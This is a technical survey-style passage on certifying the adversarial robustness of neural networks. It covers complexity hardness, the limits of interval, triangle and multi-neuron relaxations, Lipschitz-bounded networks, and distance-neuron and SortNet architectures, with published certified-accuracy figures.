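If δ is ½ or more, the answer "½ and ½" is always close enough, so the problem can be solved without looking at the network. For any δ below ½, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so an error of 0.49 is as hard to guarantee in the worst case as an error of 0.01.

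The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle with k clauses into a network, as the hardness proof for exact certification did. Each clause gets a group of neurons that returns between 1/(2k) and 1/k if the clause holds, and −1 or less if it fails. If all clauses hold, the total is at least ½. If any clause fails, the total is at most −1 + (k − 1)/k, which is negative. A final steep activation maps totals of ½ or more to outputs above ½ + δ, and totals of 0 or less to outputs below ½ − δ. Estimating the network's maximum output to within δ is therefore enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

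Real-valued inputs such as ½ caused a gap in the proof by Katz and colleagues, but they don't cause one here. A condition can help satisfy a clause only if its value is above 0.6, so an input of ½ makes both the variable and its negation false.

Finding a maximum requires showing that some input reaches a value and that no input exceeds it. This is why range approximation is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. If coNP is not contained in NP, as most complexity theorists believe, it is strictly harder than any NP-complete problem.

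### From a robust network to a certifiable one

Suppose a fast procedure could turn any network into one whose interval bounds match the original's range on every box to within some δ below ½. Running intervals once over the whole input region would then solve range approximation, which is NP-hard. So no such procedure can exist unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. Starting from an accurate network does not help, because evaluating it at single points does not give its range over a box. The same argument applies to any tighter certifier that runs fast.

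A variation on this argument shows that, for some functions that small networks can compute, any network with accurate interval bounds is probably very large. A small network can take a 3-SAT puzzle and a proposed solution as input and check whether the solution works. On a box that fixes the puzzle and lets the solution vary, the network's maximum output shows whether the puzzle is solvable. If another small network computed the same function with accurate interval bounds on every such box, it would amount to a small circuit that solves all puzzles of a given size, and complexity theorists generally believe that no such circuit exists.

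Wang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust network is hard to construct even from a robust one. Their theorem supports this if the new network must match the old one's range on every box, but certifying a finite list of inputs is much easier. Suppose there are two classes, and the boxes around listed inputs with different labels do not overlap. One can then put a rectangle test on the box around each positive input and add up the results. The interval bounds are at least 1 on every positive box and exactly 0 on every negative one. This takes four hidden layers of ReLUs and 4m + 2 neurons per positive input. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, this would take at most 188 million neurons.

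Such a network has only memorised the training set and would be useless on new images, but it shows that the hardness does not come from certifying the training data. The difficulty is finding a network that is also accurate and certifiable on inputs it has not seen, a problem the theorem does not cover. The theorem's hard cases are networks that encode logic puzzles, which a classifier of photographs need not contain. Certified training also doesn't have to convert a given network. It can choose the function and the weights together, and settle for a function that is easier to bound. The MNIST networks of Gowal and colleagues show that this can work on simple data. The worst-case result does not determine how well it can work on harder data.

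### Approximate bounds and the limiting radius

These existence theorems are consistent with the impossibility result for three points on a line because they allow an error and the impossibility result does not. Let f be the function 1 − |x| from that example, whose minimum on the box from −r to r is 1 − r. A network from the approximation theorem has a lower interval bound of at least 1 − r − δ on this box, which is positive if r is below 1 − δ. By the same calculation, the boxes around the other two points are certifiable up to that radius.

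A smaller δ brings the network closer to the limit, but covering every radius below 1 with a single network would require δ = 0, which the theorem does not allow.

### Exact bounds in machine arithmetic

The error δ can be zero on a computer. Hwang and colleagues explain that a region of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs and boxes, but only finitely many floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1, so a network needs to be correct on only finitely many boxes.

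The proof uses rounding errors to create step functions. In the common 32-bit format, for example, the numbers from 2²³ to 2²⁴ are exactly 1 apart. If x is between 0 and 1, adding 2²³ and then subtracting it gives x in real arithmetic. In this format, the sum rounds to a whole number, so the result is 0 if x is at most ½ and 1 if x is larger. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so intervals bound this step exactly.

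Making the step required no activation, so the theorem holds even for the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged, although in real arithmetic a network with this activation can compute only linear functions plus a constant. The theorem also holds for the ReLU, the sigmoid and most other activations in use.

The earlier construction does not carry over directly, because if y is small enough, 1 + y and 1 − y both round to 1 and the formula for min(1, y) returns 0 instead of y. Hwang and colleagues instead build exact indicators from rounding steps, first for boxes and then for arbitrary sets of inputs. They add one indicator for each possible output value up to the function's maximum, so the slices are as thin as possible.

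It follows that if a classifier is robust on a set of inputs at some radius, then some floating-point network makes the same predictions on those inputs, and interval analysis can prove that network robust at the same radius.

The depth of these networks depends on the activation and the number format, but not on the function. In the 32-bit format, the depth is also the same for any number of inputs from 2 to about 8 million. But the networks are too large to be practical. About 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers lie between −1 and 1, which gives more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible intervals for a single input. The construction may need an indicator for every one.

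The exactness also depends on how the computer adds and rounds. Hwang and colleagues fix the order of additions and round interval bounds the same way as the network's own values, whereas interval arithmetic normally rounds outwards to cover the exact real result. Changing the order of additions can change a floating-point result, so the proof applies only to a machine that adds in the stated order. Hwang and colleagues also cite work showing that a network proved robust in real arithmetic can still be open to attack when it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

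## The maximum of two numbers: a function that tighter relaxations still cannot bound

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, and tighter relaxations often remove their limits for functions of one variable. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation, the tightest way to relax each ReLU by itself, cannot give exact bounds on the maximum of two numbers, however deep the network. Relaxing neurons jointly gives exact bounds for the maximum but not for some other functions.

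### Functions of one variable

Interval bounds cannot prove that any ReLU network correctly classifies the points −2, 0 and 2 from the earlier example at every radius below 1. The triangle relaxation can prove this for the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For inputs between −r and r, its upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (r + x)/2 and (r − x)/2. These add up to r at every x, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − r, which is the true minimum. Interval bounds give only 1 − 2r.

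Baader and colleagues worked out which piecewise-linear functions of one variable each relaxation can bound exactly. A relaxation can bound a function exactly if some ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation gives that network's true minimum and maximum on every input box.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
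| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly (CROWN) | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer at once | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" means that at least one function in the class has no such network. A convex function's slope never decreases. The results in that column also hold for functions whose slope never increases, such as 1 − |x|.

A tighter relaxation also gives exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. Wherever the slope of a convex function changes, a one-hidden-layer network can use either a neuron that is active to the right of that point or one that is active to the left. Under the triangle relaxation, every combination of these choices gives exact bounds, so a function with ten changes of slope has 1,024 such networks. If DeepPoly always uses 0 as its lower line, only one of these networks has exact bounds.

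With the multi-neuron relaxation, one hidden layer is enough for any piecewise-linear function of one variable, because the relaxation keeps the smallest convex set containing every combination of inputs and ReLU outputs that can occur. The output of a one-hidden-layer network is a linear function of these quantities plus a constant, so its minimum and maximum over the set are values the network actually attains. The depth that a certifiable network needs therefore depends on the certifier: on the alternating points, interval bounds require a second hidden layer if the outputs are to stay at −1 and +1, while the multi-neuron relaxation bounds the one-layer zigzag exactly.

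This precision takes a lot of computation. The same argument works for any number of inputs, so a method that could always compute the joint relaxation of a layer could also find the exact range of any one-hidden-layer network. Sälzer and Lange's result implies that finding that range is NP-hard.

With two or more inputs, some functions need a second hidden layer regardless of the certifier. One example is max(0, x, y). Its slope changes along three half-lines that meet at the origin, but the slope of a neuron in the first hidden layer changes along a whole line. Baader and colleagues cite a theorem that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough to compute any piecewise-linear function of d inputs, which means two layers for two inputs and ten for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

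### The maximum on the unit square

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x is larger than y, the ReLU adds the difference to y, and otherwise it adds nothing. The exact range of this function on a box is easy to find by hand. Raising x or y never lowers the maximum, so the smallest value is at the box's bottom-left corner and the largest is at its top-right corner. On the unit square, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the range is 0 to 1.

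Interval arithmetic gives x − y a range from −1 to 1, so the ReLU ranges from 0 to 1. Adding y, which also ranges from 0 to 1, gives an upper bound of 2.

The triangle relaxation's upper line, (v + 1)/2 with v = x − y, gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 at x = y = 1. At that corner the ReLU's input is 0, so its true output is 0, but the relaxation allows ½. It treats v as a number that can be anything from −1 to 1, although v cannot be positive when y is 1. The lower bound is exact, because the relaxation keeps both lower lines of the ReLU.

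### Why more layers do not help

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network, however deep, can compute max(x, y) and have a triangle relaxation that is exact on every box. The proof focuses on points near the line x = y, where the function changes slope.

A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Some point on the line x = y therefore has a small neighbourhood in which ReLUs switch on or off only along that line. A ReLU that never switches there is linear, and the relaxation is exact for it. If a ReLU switches, its input is zero on the line and linear on either side, so the input depends only on z = x − y.

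This makes it possible to merge the layers. A weighted sum of ReLUs that all switch at z = 0 equals γz + α ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. A ReLU applied to such a sum has the same form, with different numbers. Baader and colleagues show that replacing the longer expression with the shorter one never loosens the triangle bounds. Repeating this layer by layer turns a network of any depth into

b + w₁x + w₂y + α ReLU(x − y).

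The only numbers that make this equal to max(x, y) give y + ReLU(x − y) again. On a square with side s and two corners on the line x = y, the upper bound for this expression is too high by s/2. The original network's bounds cannot be tighter, so they are inexact too.

The theorem is compatible with the approximation theorems for intervals because those allow a small error. In a larger network, the neighbourhood in this proof can be smaller, and the error on a square inside it shrinks with the size of the square.

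The theorem also concerns a single network that must be exact on every box. If only the unit square matters, a second hidden layer solves the problem:

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)).

This network computes the smaller of 1 and max(x, y), which equals max(x, y) on the unit square. The outer ReLU is never negative, so the output never exceeds 1, and even interval bounds are exact. But when x and y are restricted to between 0 and 0.5, the cap at 1 has no effect, and the triangle bound is 0.75 instead of the exact 0.5.

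### The convex relaxation barrier in trained networks

In 2019, before these theorems, Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of certifiers, including some that looked quite different, could do no better than the triangle relaxation. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They then measured how much precision a certifier loses on trained networks when it relaxes each ReLU separately.

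The fast certifiers in this family take shortcuts, which alone could explain their poor results. Salman and colleagues removed these shortcuts by solving two optimisation problems for every hidden neuron to find the tightest lower and upper bounds that the triangle relaxation allows. They then solved further problems for the output, using a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes for all this work.

The table below gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The figures are estimates of the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network already misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a permitted change. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certifiers give an upper bound. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so it sometimes gave only a range.

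| Training | Radius | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bounds | Fast certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bounds improved on the fast certifier by about 10 percentage points. At least 27% of the test images were robust but still could not be certified. A faster or more careful algorithm of the same kind could not have closed that gap.

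Certified training, by contrast, minimised a bound from the same family of relaxations, and the best triangle bounds missed fewer than 3% of the images for the resulting network. Salman and colleagues therefore pointed out that the barrier need not prevent certified training, because the weights can adapt to the certifier. They also expected tighter bounds to always give better results, but later training experiments contradict this.

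### Keeping a neuron's inputs together

The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) instead relaxes it as a function of the individual inputs. The paper still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier on a standard set of test networks.

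The maximum shows why this helps. As a function of x and y on the unit square, ReLU(x − y) is never more than 1 − y, because x is at most 1. Adding y gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (1 − y) = 1,

which is the exact upper bound. The relaxation gets there by keeping the connection between y and the ReLU's output that the triangle relaxation discards.

Mao and colleagues' work on multi-neuron relaxations uses the same inequality and extends it to the maximum of any number of inputs. The network first finds the larger of x₁ and x₂, then compares the result with x₃, and so on. Each result can vary independently of the inputs not yet used, so the argument applies at every step. The relaxation needs to treat only one ReLU per layer this way.

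Baader and colleagues classify this technique as a multi-neuron relaxation, whereas Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe it as a single-neuron one. Either way, the theorem about the maximum does not cover it, because that theorem applies to relaxations that use only the sum entering each ReLU.

### Where joint relaxation fails

A joint relaxation of each layer is exact for every network with one hidden layer, but two hidden layers can be enough to make it fail. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer has two neurons:

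u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This takes four ReLUs in a second hidden layer, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

The sum of the two expressions inside the first-layer ReLUs is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. So if both neurons are active, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1. If only one is active, it can reach 2. The pairs (u₁, u₂) that can occur therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2).

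The network outputs |1 − u₁| + |1 − u₂|, the distance from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1) measured along the axes. In the triangle this equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the spikes one of the two terms is always 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), although no input produces it. The output at this midpoint would be 0. A layer-by-layer relaxation cannot exclude the point later, because its constraints for the second hidden layer must allow every pair already allowed. Even the tightest relaxation of this kind therefore gives a lower bound of 0.

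Multiplying the output weights by T raises the true minimum to T and leaves the bound at 0, so the error can be as large as one likes. Rescaling leaves the error the same in relation to the network's true range, but Mao and colleagues prove that this relative error can be arbitrarily large as well. A simple instance is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)),

which is 0 for every x between −1 and 1. The inputs 1 and −1 give first-layer values of (1, 0) and (0, 2). At their midpoint, (½, 1), the output would be ½, so a layer-by-layer relaxation gives an upper bound of at least ½ for a network whose output never changes.

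### Relaxing several layers at once

Some certifiers also keep constraints that link several consecutive layers. A relaxation that covers the whole network is exact, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that computing the tightest such relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem. The remaining option is to cover a large part of the network at a time.

Mao and colleagues prove that this does not work in general either. For any fraction below 1, such as 99%, and any size of error, there is a network for which even the best relaxation spanning that fraction of its layers has an error at least that large.

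The proof inserts layers that only copy their inputs. In the two-input example, these layers go between the neurons that compute u₁ and u₂ and the neurons that use those values. With enough copying layers, the relaxation never treats both parts of the network together, so it still allows the impossible point (1, 1). Mao and colleagues count each affine step and each ReLU step as a separate layer, which gives this network five layers. Adding seven copying layers, for a total of twelve, is enough to prevent any relaxation that spans six layers from ruling out that point.

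A relaxation that spans five layers bounds the original network exactly but not the deeper one, although both compute the same function. Extra depth can therefore make a network harder to certify.

Mao and colleagues call the general result a universal convex barrier and extend it from the ReLU to activations such as the sigmoid. The barrier applies to certifiers that compute only a single convex relaxation. A certifier can still be complete if it first changes the network or divides the input region.

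### Rewriting the network

For any network f and any convex input region with flat sides, such as a box, Mao and colleagues show that another network computes the same function on that region and has exact bounds under the best layer-by-layer relaxation. Their construction adds a block that clips the output. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f on the region, the new network computes

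m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − M).

This equals f whenever f lies between m and M, as it always does for real inputs. If the relaxation allows an impossible value below m or above M, the block returns m or M instead. In the two-input example, m is 1 and M is 2, so the impossible output of 0 becomes 1.

The rewriting adds one hidden layer with two ReLUs per output, so the network grows very little. But the construction requires knowing m and M in advance, which are the numbers the certifier was supposed to find. They also change with the input region, so a block built for the box around one image will usually not give exact bounds on the box around another. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable network exists but doesn't provide a practical way to certify anything.

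An earlier version of the paper used a construction that copied the inputs into every hidden layer, adding width but no depth. Copying the inputs is not enough, as another example from Mao and colleagues shows. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and its first hidden layer consists of ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x). The first neuron already copies the input, shifted by 1, but the relaxation still allows the impossible combination (1, ½).

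The paper's abstract presents completeness through rewriting as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve. On a fixed region, however, even intervals can achieve it if the clipping block puts one ReLU inside the other:

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)).

This takes two extra hidden layers instead of one, and it works for the same reason as the step function on the line. The impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues does not rule it out, because that theorem applies only when one network must be exact on every box. Joint relaxation has an advantage under that stricter requirement, because it is exact on every box for the one-neuron network that computes max(x, y), while no network that computes this function is exact on every box under the triangle relaxation.

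### Dividing the input region

The other remedy leaves the network unchanged and divides the inputs into parts. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a part if the values that can occur at each layer form a convex set. In the two-input example, three parts are enough, one for the triangle and one for each axis with its spike, and the relaxation gives the correct minimum of 1 on each. Two parts are too few, because no convex set of pairs that can occur contains more than one of the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (½, ½).

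The number of parts into which a certifier must divide the input region depends on the relaxation and on the shape of the parts. For max(x, y) on the unit square, joint relaxation needs no division. The triangle relaxation needs two parts, one where x is larger and one where y is larger, so that the ReLU is linear on each.

Splitting the input region into boxes never makes interval bounds exact on this network. With a k by k grid of equal boxes, the interval upper bound is 1 + 1/k, so a ten-by-ten grid gives 1.1, which may be tight enough for a robustness certificate.

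The differences grow with the number of inputs. For the maximum of d numbers, Mao and colleagues calculate that branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, which is 524,288 for 20 numbers. Joint relaxation needs only one case, and its number of constraints grows in proportion to d.

In the worst case, joint relaxation never needs more cases than branch and bound that keeps splitting until every ReLU has a fixed state. But each case can take much longer, and dividing a region into suitable convex parts can also take a lot of computation. Mao and colleagues suggest using efficient multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound, but leave designing a fast algorithm to future work.

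## Logical AND and OR: when Lipschitz-bounded networks need depth

The maximum of two numbers, which convex relaxations struggle to bound, causes a different problem for certificates based on the Lipschitz constant. Researchers usually control that constant by limiting the weights in every layer. In the maximum norm, networks with such limits cannot approximate the maximum closely at any depth, and their certified radii for logical AND and OR can only be tiny. Neurons that sort numbers in pairs avoid this problem but need many layers, while neurons that measure distances avoid it with only one hidden layer.

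### Limiting the weights in every layer

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, call a network a standard Lipschitz network if it meets two conditions:

- In each row of each weight matrix, the absolute values add up to at most 1.
- Each activation acts on one number at a time, and its output never changes by more than its input does. The ReLU and the absolute value both qualify.

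Each layer then has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in the maximum norm, so the whole network does too, at any depth. Changing the input by ε can lower the correct score by at most ε and raise a rival score by at most ε, so the certificate covers every radius below half the margin. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, computing such a certificate takes a single run of the network.

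### The best radius on black-and-white data

In a Boolean dataset, every input coordinate is 0 or 1, as in an image with only black and white pixels, and every label is 0 or 1. Any two different inputs differ by 1 in at least one coordinate, so their distance in the maximum norm is exactly 1. If their labels differ, no classifier can be robust at both inputs for a radius above ½.

A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches this radius on every Boolean dataset. Its score for each class is minus the distance from the input to the closest data point of that class. At a data point, the correct class scores 0 and the other class scores −1, so the margin is 1. Moving the input by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the margin certifies every radius below ½.

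### The limit for AND, OR and other symmetric functions

Standard Lipschitz networks do much worse, even on very simple labels. A Boolean function is symmetric if its value depends only on how many inputs are 1. Examples are AND (all of them), OR (at least one), majority (at least half) and parity (an odd number). Theorem 3.5 of Zhang and colleagues says that for every symmetric function of d inputs that is not constant, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify every point at a radius above

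1/(2d).

The limit holds for any number of layers and neurons and for any permitted activation. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the limit is 1/1568, or about 0.00064. The usual test radii for MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3, are far larger, and even one grey level in an ordinary image file, 1/255, is about six times the limit.

For AND, the dataset can consist of one all-white image labeled 1 and 784 images labeled 0, each with a single black pixel.

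### Why depth does not help

The proof pairs the all-white image with each of the others. In the i-th pair, only pixel i differs, and it differs by 1. A first-layer neuron with weights w₁ to w_d therefore changes by at most |wᵢ| between the two images. Over all d pairs, its changes add up to at most

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

The neuron can respond fully to one pixel or slightly to all of them, but its total response is at most 1.

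A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such neurons. Its total response is at most the weighted sum of theirs, and the weights again add up to at most 1, so its total response is also at most 1, no matter how many layers are added.

The two class scores together have a total response of at most 2, so in some pair their changes add up to at most 2/d. The two images in that pair have different labels, so if the network classifies both correctly, a different class has the higher score at each image. The margins at the two images therefore add up to at most 2/d, so at least one margin is at most 1/d and certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

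For AND, a network without hidden layers reaches this limit. Its score for class 1 is the average of all pixels minus (1 − 1/(2d)), and its score for class 0 is the negative of that. One black pixel lowers the average by 1/d, so the margin is 1/d on both sides. Zhang and colleagues show that networks can reach the limit for any symmetric function, using an activation designed for that function.

By the same argument, a network that classifies the all-white image correctly can certify at most ten of the 784 other images at radius 0.1. But a network that always answers 0 can certify all 784 and gets only the all-white image wrong, so a network can reach high certified accuracy on this dataset without learning anything.

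Zhang and colleagues find it unsurprising, given the theorem, that standard Lipschitz networks perform poorly on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. However, the proof relies on pairs of inputs that differ in only one pixel, with a different pixel for each pair. Digits from different classes usually differ in many pixels, and a neuron can add up those differences, so the figure of 0.00064 does not apply to MNIST.

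### Approximating the maximum

The same argument limits how well these networks can approximate the maximum. On Boolean inputs, the largest of d numbers is their OR, the smallest is their AND, and the k-th largest is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1. These functions, called order statistics, all have Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm. Yet Theorem 3.6 says that for d ≥ 2, every standard Lipschitz network differs from the k-th largest input by at least

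½ − 1/(2d)

somewhere on the region where all inputs lie between 0 and 1.

For the maximum of d inputs, the proof pairs the all-zero vector with each vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The maximum rises by 1 in every pair, but in at least one pair the network's output changes by at most 1/d. The errors at those two points therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so the larger error is at least half that. With two inputs, the worst-case error is at least ¼. With 784 inputs, it is at least 0.499, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering ½.

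An earlier explanation for the weakness of these networks focused on the activation. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) noted that the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a network with limited weights loses slope whenever a ReLU switches off. For the Euclidean norm, they proved that such a network cannot compute |x|. An activation that both rises and falls, such as the absolute value, fixes this example. But Theorem 3.6 covers these activations too, so with two or more inputs the obstacle in the maximum norm is the limit on the weighted sums.

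### What the limit depends on

A ReLU network can always meet the weight limits without changing its answers. If a layer's weights and biases are divided by a constant and the later biases are scaled to match, the highest score stays the highest. The theorem therefore limits the robustness that the margin can certify, not the network's actual robustness.

Take AND with two inputs between 0 and 1. It is true when the smaller input is above ½, and min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x). The weights in y − x have an absolute sum of 2, so this network breaks the limit. A rescaled version meets it:

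⅓y − ⅔ ReLU(½y − ½x) = ⅓ min(x, y).

Let the score for class 1 be this output minus 1/6, and let the score for class 0 be the negative of the class 1 score. The margin is then 1/3 at all four Boolean points, which certifies a radius of 1/6, although the network is robust at every radius below 1/2. The network that averages its inputs certifies a larger radius, 1/4, but its true radius is also only 1/4.

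The rescaled network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of ⅓, but the layer limits guarantee only that it is at most 1. A certifier using the true constant could prove the full radius of ½. Zhang and colleagues mention tighter estimates of the constant as a way around their theorems, though they make certification slower.

The limit also depends on the norm. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (2026) shows that ReLU networks with a norm limit on every weight matrix can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but not under the maximum norm. The construction may need arbitrarily many layers, and the result does not address whether training can find such networks.

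### Sorting in pairs

Anil and colleagues replaced the activation with GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. The version most used in practice, MaxMin, has groups of two and returns the larger and the smaller value. Sorting never increases the largest change in any coordinate, so the certificate still works. They proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 if there is no limit on depth.

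The earlier argument doesn't apply to MaxMin networks because each sorting step can double a neuron's total response. For example, max(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 if either input does, so its total response is 2. After h hidden layers, the total can be as high as 2ʰ. Computing the maximum of d numbers requires a total of d, so it takes at least log₂ d hidden layers, which rounds up to 10 for 784 inputs. Ten layers are enough if each one keeps the larger number of every pair, as in a knockout tournament.

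With fewer layers, making the network wider does not help. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments used MaxMin networks with at most three hidden layers because deeper ones are hard to train. A network with three hidden layers that computes the maximum of 784 numbers still has an error of at least 0.49 on some input.

Some Boolean functions need far more depth. The depth a MaxMin network needs to represent every Boolean function of d inputs grows in proportion to d (Theorem 3.10). The proof turns the network into a logic circuit.

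The output must change by a full 1 between points with different labels, while no input changes by more than 1. Because a neuron's weights add up to at most 1, the neuron can change by a full 1 only if every neuron feeding into it does too. For example, (a + b)/2 goes from 0 to 1 only if a and b both do. The network could then use a alone, with weight 1. Zhang and colleagues show that one can simplify the whole network this way without adding layers or neurons. Each weighted sum then reduces to one value, possibly reversed, or a constant. Reversing a value computes NOT, taking the larger of two computes OR, and taking the smaller computes AND.

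This leaves a circuit whose gates have at most two inputs. Such a circuit with M layers and one output needs at most 2ᴹ⁺¹ − 1 gates. Claude Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2ᵈ/d gates, so M must grow in proportion to d. A depth of d + ⌈log₂ d⌉ hidden layers is always enough, which is 794 layers for 784 inputs.

The theorem requires outputs of exactly 0 and 1, which are necessary for the full radius of ½. If a much smaller radius is enough, a shallow MaxMin network can fit any Boolean dataset. Pairing a neuron with the constant 0 turns MaxMin into a ReLU, and one hidden layer of ReLUs can fit any finite dataset with its weights scaled down to meet the Lipschitz bound.

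### Neurons that measure distance

A neuron that compares all its inputs at once removes the need for this depth. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, introduced the maximum-norm distance neuron mentioned earlier. It computes

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where w is the stored vector, b is a constant and the maximum runs over all inputs. Moving the input by ε changes the distance by at most ε, so these neurons need no limit on their weights.

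With b = −1, one such neuron can compute the OR of any selection of Boolean inputs and their negations:

- For an input that should count directly, set wᵢ = −1. The distance is 2 if the input is 1, and 1 if it is 0.
- For an input that should count negated, set wᵢ = 2. The distance is 1 if the input is 1, and 2 if it is 0.
- For an input that should not count, set wᵢ = ½. The distance is always ½, which is too small to matter.

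Every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs. For instance, "exactly one of x and y" means "x and not y, or y and not x". An AND is the negation of an OR, since "x and not y" is false exactly when "not x, or y" is true. The network for this example is

h₁ = max(|x − 2|, |y + 1|) − 1,
h₂ = max(|x + 1|, |y − 2|) − 1,
output = max(|h₁ − 2|, |h₂ − 2|) − 1.

If x = 1 and y = 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 1. If x and y are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and the output is 0. The same method works for any Boolean function, with one hidden neuron for each AND. Zhang and colleagues state in Theorem 3.8 that one hidden layer is enough for every Boolean function and for every order statistic on a bounded region.

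An OR of ANDs can have up to 2ᵈ terms. A MaxMin network must combine them in pairs, which takes d rounds. A distance neuron combines them all in one step, so in this case it removes the need for that depth.

However, the hidden layer may have to be very large. The construction for the median of 20 numbers uses 184,756 hidden neurons, one for every choice of ten inputs. A deeper distance network can instead sort the numbers step by step, so its size grows only polynomially with d.

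Sorting a whole layer at once also avoids the need for depth. Anil and colleagues trained networks with Euclidean weight limits to learn a cone-shaped function of 512 inputs, where a perfect score is 1. MaxMin networks scored 0.72 with three layers and 0.88 with seven, while ReLU networks scored 0.46 and 0.49. Networks that sorted each whole layer scored 1.00 with three layers, but Anil and colleagues found that full sorting was often harder to train than MaxMin.

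### Training distance networks

The nearest-neighbour classifier is a distance network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron stores one training image, and each output neuron finds the smallest distance for its class. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) use this construction to prove the result on well-separated data mentioned earlier. CIFAR-10 counts as well separated at the common test radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, because images from different classes are more than 0.21 apart.

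Training did not produce such networks. The maximum depends on a single coordinate, so almost all of a neuron's gradient is zero. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained a distance network directly, each pass through the data updated fewer than 1% of the parameters. They replaced the maximum with a smoother distance, the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers, and raised p from 8 to 1,000 during training. Deeper networks also fitted the training data worse than shallower ones at first. To fix this, the researchers set the starting weights so that each layer initially passed on its inputs.

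The smoother distance caused another problem because its Lipschitz constant is not 1. In a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with p = 8, the constant could reach about 568, so a large margin early in training was weak evidence of robustness. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images had the margin set as the target in the loss function. With the same architecture, switching to a loss that rewards accuracy first and the margin only later raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, so the lower result was due to the training method, not the architecture.

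### SortNet

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues combined sorting and distance neurons in a design called SortNet. Each neuron shifts its inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. GroupSort and distance networks are both special cases.

Sorting every neuron's inputs would be slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some 0 ≤ ρ < 1. During training, the network drops each input with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The largest value is kept with probability 1 − ρ. The second largest becomes the maximum with probability (1 − ρ)ρ, which requires keeping it and dropping the largest. The average result therefore equals the weighted sum, without any sorting. With ρ = 0, the neuron uses only the maximum and can act as a distance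 neuron.

The table gives certified accuracies from the 2022 paper. The relaxation row shows the best result in each column among methods that train with fast relaxations.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin network | 79.0% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Fast relaxations | 97.95% | 93.10% | 53.97% | 34.97% |
| Distance network | 97.95% | 93.20% | 54.12% | 40.06% |
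| SortNet | 98.14% | 93.40% | 56.94% | 40.39% |

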